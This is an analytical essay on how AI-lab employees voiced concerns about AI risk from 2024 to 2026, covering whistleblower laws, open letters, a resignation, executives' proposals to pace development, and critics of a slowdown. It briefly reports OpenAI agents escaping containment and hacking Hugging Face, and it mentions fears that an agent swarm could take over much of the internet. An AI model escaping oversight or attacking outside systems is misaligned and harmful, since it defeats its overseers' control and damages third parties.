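In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them involved no lawbreaking. They asked AI companies to accept four principles. The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly cover these principles, as does the EU's whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

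| Request in 2024 | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts or financial penalties to stop criticism about risks | Bars contracts that stop certain employees reporting grave dangers to authorities or managers | Employees can't sign away their right to report a breach |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and keep directors informed | The Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports |
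| A culture in which staff can discuss risks openly | Not covered | Not covered |
| No retaliation for going public after other channels fail | Not covered | Covered for breaches of the law, under certain conditions |

SB 53 partly fills the gap the signatories described, because an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU rules protect more kinds of workers, including contractors and former staff, but only when they report a breach. Both offer little protection to someone who trains models, knows of no violation and thinks the whole industry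 is moving too fast.

### A taboo and a joint statement

Fear of looking foolish can also keep people silent, and better contracts don't remove it. Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI’s Threat to Humanity?*, a 2023 article, quotes David Krueger as saying there had been a taboo on warning of human extinction, and that people who broke it expected colleagues to mock them and their job prospects to suffer. These two fears are hard to separate in research, where the colleagues who laugh at an idea may also decide whom to hire.

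In May 2023 Krueger helped organise a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including senior people at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Krueger said he wanted researchers "to know that they're in good company." This public agreement was meant to make dissent easier, whereas critics of consensus usually describe agreement making dissent harder. The statement could attract so many signatures partly because it didn't estimate the probability of extinction or propose a remedy.

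It didn't remove the taboo. In September 2026 Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation at the non-profit ControlAI, said people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they feared seeming alarmist or extreme. That is one campaigner's impression, but it closely matches what Krueger said three years earlier.

The statement also didn't help everyone with an unpopular view. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in the same 2023 article that the discussion of existential risk was based on speculation and not science. Daniel Schoenberger, a former Google lawyer, thought AI companies benefited from the hype. To people like them, a fear that executives of leading companies had just endorsed didn't look like a minority concern that needed protection.

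### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

A group of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress. By the time Willison described the letter on his blog, 1,324 employees had signed it.

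Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, which asked for rights against their employers. The 2026 letter asked nothing of employers, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Comparing the number of signatures is misleading because an employee risks little by signing a letter that the head of the company has also signed.

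The wording was also cautious, and Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting and explained how it had attracted so many signatures. The drafters asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" instead of the pause earlier campaigners had sought, and didn't spell out the full extent of the threat. Someone who thought a slowdown might be needed in ten years could sign alongside someone who wanted one at once. The letter proposed a measure, which the 2023 signatories had not done, but it didn't name extinction as they had.

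This looks like the softening that critics of consensus complain about, and the employees' own organisers did it before any executive or official replied. But the choice was reasonable. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In the example of the ten employees, people stay silent because they don't know what the others would do, and a mild letter with a thousand signatures can reduce that uncertainty more than a blunt one with thirty.

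OpenAI answered that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its own research supported the need for such tools, as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by then AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone, as in the earlier pausing game.

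### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models at Anthropic and was previously at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he claimed their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, not that it was fake.

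Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He gave up equity he would have earned by staying, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned. Ordinary pay schedules can create this kind of pressure without a gagging clause, because they reward people for waiting. Leaving early also made Coxon more believable, because he had no shares to gain from and critics often suspect AI employees of exaggerating the technology's power to raise the value of theirs.

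The whistleblower laws would have given him little protection. He published no documents and pointed to no specific violation, his job was to train models, and he addressed the public instead of a regulator. If he had raised his concerns through the channels that SB 53 protects, far fewer people would have heard him. Axios counted more than 115 million views of his post within about a day.

One Anthropic employee responded in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had made the group chat public and that this was a good thing. These messages are evidence against one version of the complaint about consensus, that employees keep a worry to themselves because their colleagues don't share it. At least in that chat, employees agreed about the worry but had not voiced it to outsiders.

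Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a related accusation from Coxon's post, that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, these executives and researchers are masking. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up that week.

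A few messages from one chat can't show what Anthropic's whole staff thinks, though. Someone who considered Coxon hysterical might well have kept quiet that day, for the reason Granovetter's example suggests.

### Amodei's essay and its reception

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

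The July letter's signatories had asked only for the means to arrange a slowdown, but Amodei wanted one now. He still did not go nearly as far as some of his employees wanted. The Irish Times reported that workers at several companies were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

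Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Altman had told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

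Musk's three words committed him to little, as his next remark shows. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei had proposed almost the opposite, slowing the improvement of the models themselves. Withholding capabilities from the public also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the models involved hadn't been released.

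### What had happened by December

| What employees wanted | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US support for international tools to set the pace (July letter) | President Trump had rejected a slowdown, though the White House had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
| Stronger ways to hold companies to their safety commitments | Anthropic had begun admitting outside evaluators |
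| A pause until safeguards are ready (some staff, September) | Amodei still opposed a general pause, but Anthropic had delayed one model by at least six weeks |
| An end to training new models (some staff, November) | No leading company had agreed |

Anthropic started to keep its promise on evaluators within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR began to receive employee-like access in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Accenture, a consulting firm, is also embedding evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for this, though the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators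 may see or how they should report it.

An earlier METR study shows why those details matter. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and let it reach its own conclusions, which is a good sign, but it also redacted a lot of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would help others speed up too. He may well be right, but a company could use the same argument to withhold whatever embarrassed it.

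At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was too slow. He called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The postponement is the only item in the table that directly slowed anything.

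However, the delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic worked twice as fast as it did a year ago but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 1.77 times as much progress over the year. The pause probably slows progress less than this, since other research continues while the training run waits. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more over time.

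In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. None of the five headings concerns employees' right to speak, which was the purpose of the 2024 letter. Embedded evaluators can talk to employees directly and might pass on a warning, but they are a poor substitute for a right because the company decides which evaluators to invite.

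Some employees had concerns that the debate about pace hardly touched. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias describes a letter from April 2026 in which more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work for the Pentagon because they feared autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei's three steps don't cover what companies sell to armed forces. A similar campaign in 2018 had persuaded Google to let a contract for analysing drone footage lapse. Google could meet such a demand by itself, whereas slowing frontier AI development also depends on its rivals.

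### Heard, or overtaken by events

On an optimistic reading, the dissenters won a good deal. In July OpenAI expected that pacing would be needed at some point, and by mid-September its chief executive agreed that it was needed now. Anthropic let in outsiders and delayed a model. Few of the standards committees and expert panels discussed earlier responded to objectors nearly as quickly.

But Amodei attributed his change of mind to the accelerating use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He didn't list the employees' letter or Coxon's resignation as reasons, though he borrowed the letter's title and mentioned wrestling with the risks alongside his staff. An executive might be reluctant to admit yielding to pressure, so his account isn't decisive. However, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people had said what Coxon said many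 times before, in one form or another. If the same message failed for years and then succeeded within a week, something other than the message probably made the difference.

Waiting for incidents isn't necessarily suppression. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to be worth studying for signs of deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the danger. On this account, the people who wanted a pause in 2023 lost the argument on its merits, and the evidence changed later.

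His argument is weaker against those who wanted preparations. Laws, evaluators and agreements with other countries take years to arrange, and companies could have started on all of them while the models were still weak. In September 2026, Anthropic was still working out what an embedded evaluator should be allowed to see. The company also had to learn from an attack, which happened to do little damage. But Amodei himself fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

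Employees who wanted a stop don't seem to think they have been heard. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted companies to stop training new ones. Multiple employees felt that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were. The sources are unnamed, so readers can't judge how representative they are, and people with a grievance are more likely to call a reporter. Their anonymity also suggests that criticising one's own employer still feels dangerous, even after Leahy's "dam break" in September.

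An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The employees who proposed stopping training therefore got a response, but neither company explained why it would not stop. Amodei gave reasons in an essay a week later: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. thezvi, who wants stricter measures, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for the last of these.

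The employees' dissent seems to have affected the timing and vocabulary of the executives' response more than its content. Coxon's post made it hard for executives to say nothing that week, and they could adopt a word from the July letter without promising to stop. The attack on Hugging Face also gave them a reason to respond, and nobody can know what they would have said without it, so this is a judgement about plausibility.

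### The people who reject the new consensus

After rival chief executives agreed on a slower pace, the dissenters were those who opposed slowing down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, called the safety fears "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Chinese officials called them fearmongering. Advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suspect a slowdown would protect companies that keep their models closed.

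Huang also said in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that a developer whose model caused damage would face enormous civil and criminal liability. He still considered the fears a distraction. His implied argument, that existing law already gives companies a strong reason to be careful, is plausible for ordinary accidents. It fails if nobody would survive to sue, or if the damage would exceed what the company could pay. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion.

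Nvidia also profits from the boom that a slowdown would interrupt. But under Martin's double standard test, anyone who dismisses Huang because of his shares should be equally suspicious of Amodei because of his. Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and its shares rose almost 16% on the day he announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the caution is marketing.

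Yann LeCun told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get most of their information through AI. If he is right, rules that leave only a few approved developers would make the worst outcome more likely, even if they were proposed for safety. Amodei wants outside evaluators to watch those developers, which addresses their carelessness but not their influence over what everyone else reads.

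Whether a slowdown favours the leading companies depends on its design. If a rival is six months behind the leader and every developer halves its pace, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader has longer to profit from its advantage. A rule that holds back only models above a certain level of capability until their safety improves would stop the leader first and let the rival catch up. Amodei's November proposal includes such a rule, which makes it hard to dismiss as a plan to lock in Anthropic's position.

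The cost of compliance is a better argument for the critics. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for embedded evaluation. A law requiring every developer to pay for something similar would ruin a small laboratory. Exempting small developers would solve most of that problem, but the exemption would also cover any that had a dangerous model.

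Tom's Hardware gives a commercial reason for suspicion, which is that restrictions keeping Chinese open-weight models out of Western markets would help Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, generally cheaper than the best Western ones. The article concedes that it is speculating about motives. Anthropic has said that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though Willison notes that it has called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

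Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Amodei's text gives this complaint some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI," and he wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. A government that expects to stay behind has little reason to join a slowdown on those terms. That is a serious objection to the plan, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real, and President Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control.

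Huang, LeCun and the Chinese government have large audiences, and the American president agrees with them about a slowdown, so it would be odd to describe them as suppressed. The sceptics most likely to go unheard work at the frontier companies. Field's small survey found such scepticism among industry respondents, and at least some of them probably still hold that view. An employee who thinks the fear of AI has gone too far now has to contradict the chief executive as well as colleagues.

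A petition leaves out employees who dissent but don't sign. A confidential survey of all technical staff could count them if it included questions about a pause, a slower pace and no change, and if someone outside the company published the totals. The embedded evaluators could already run such a survey.
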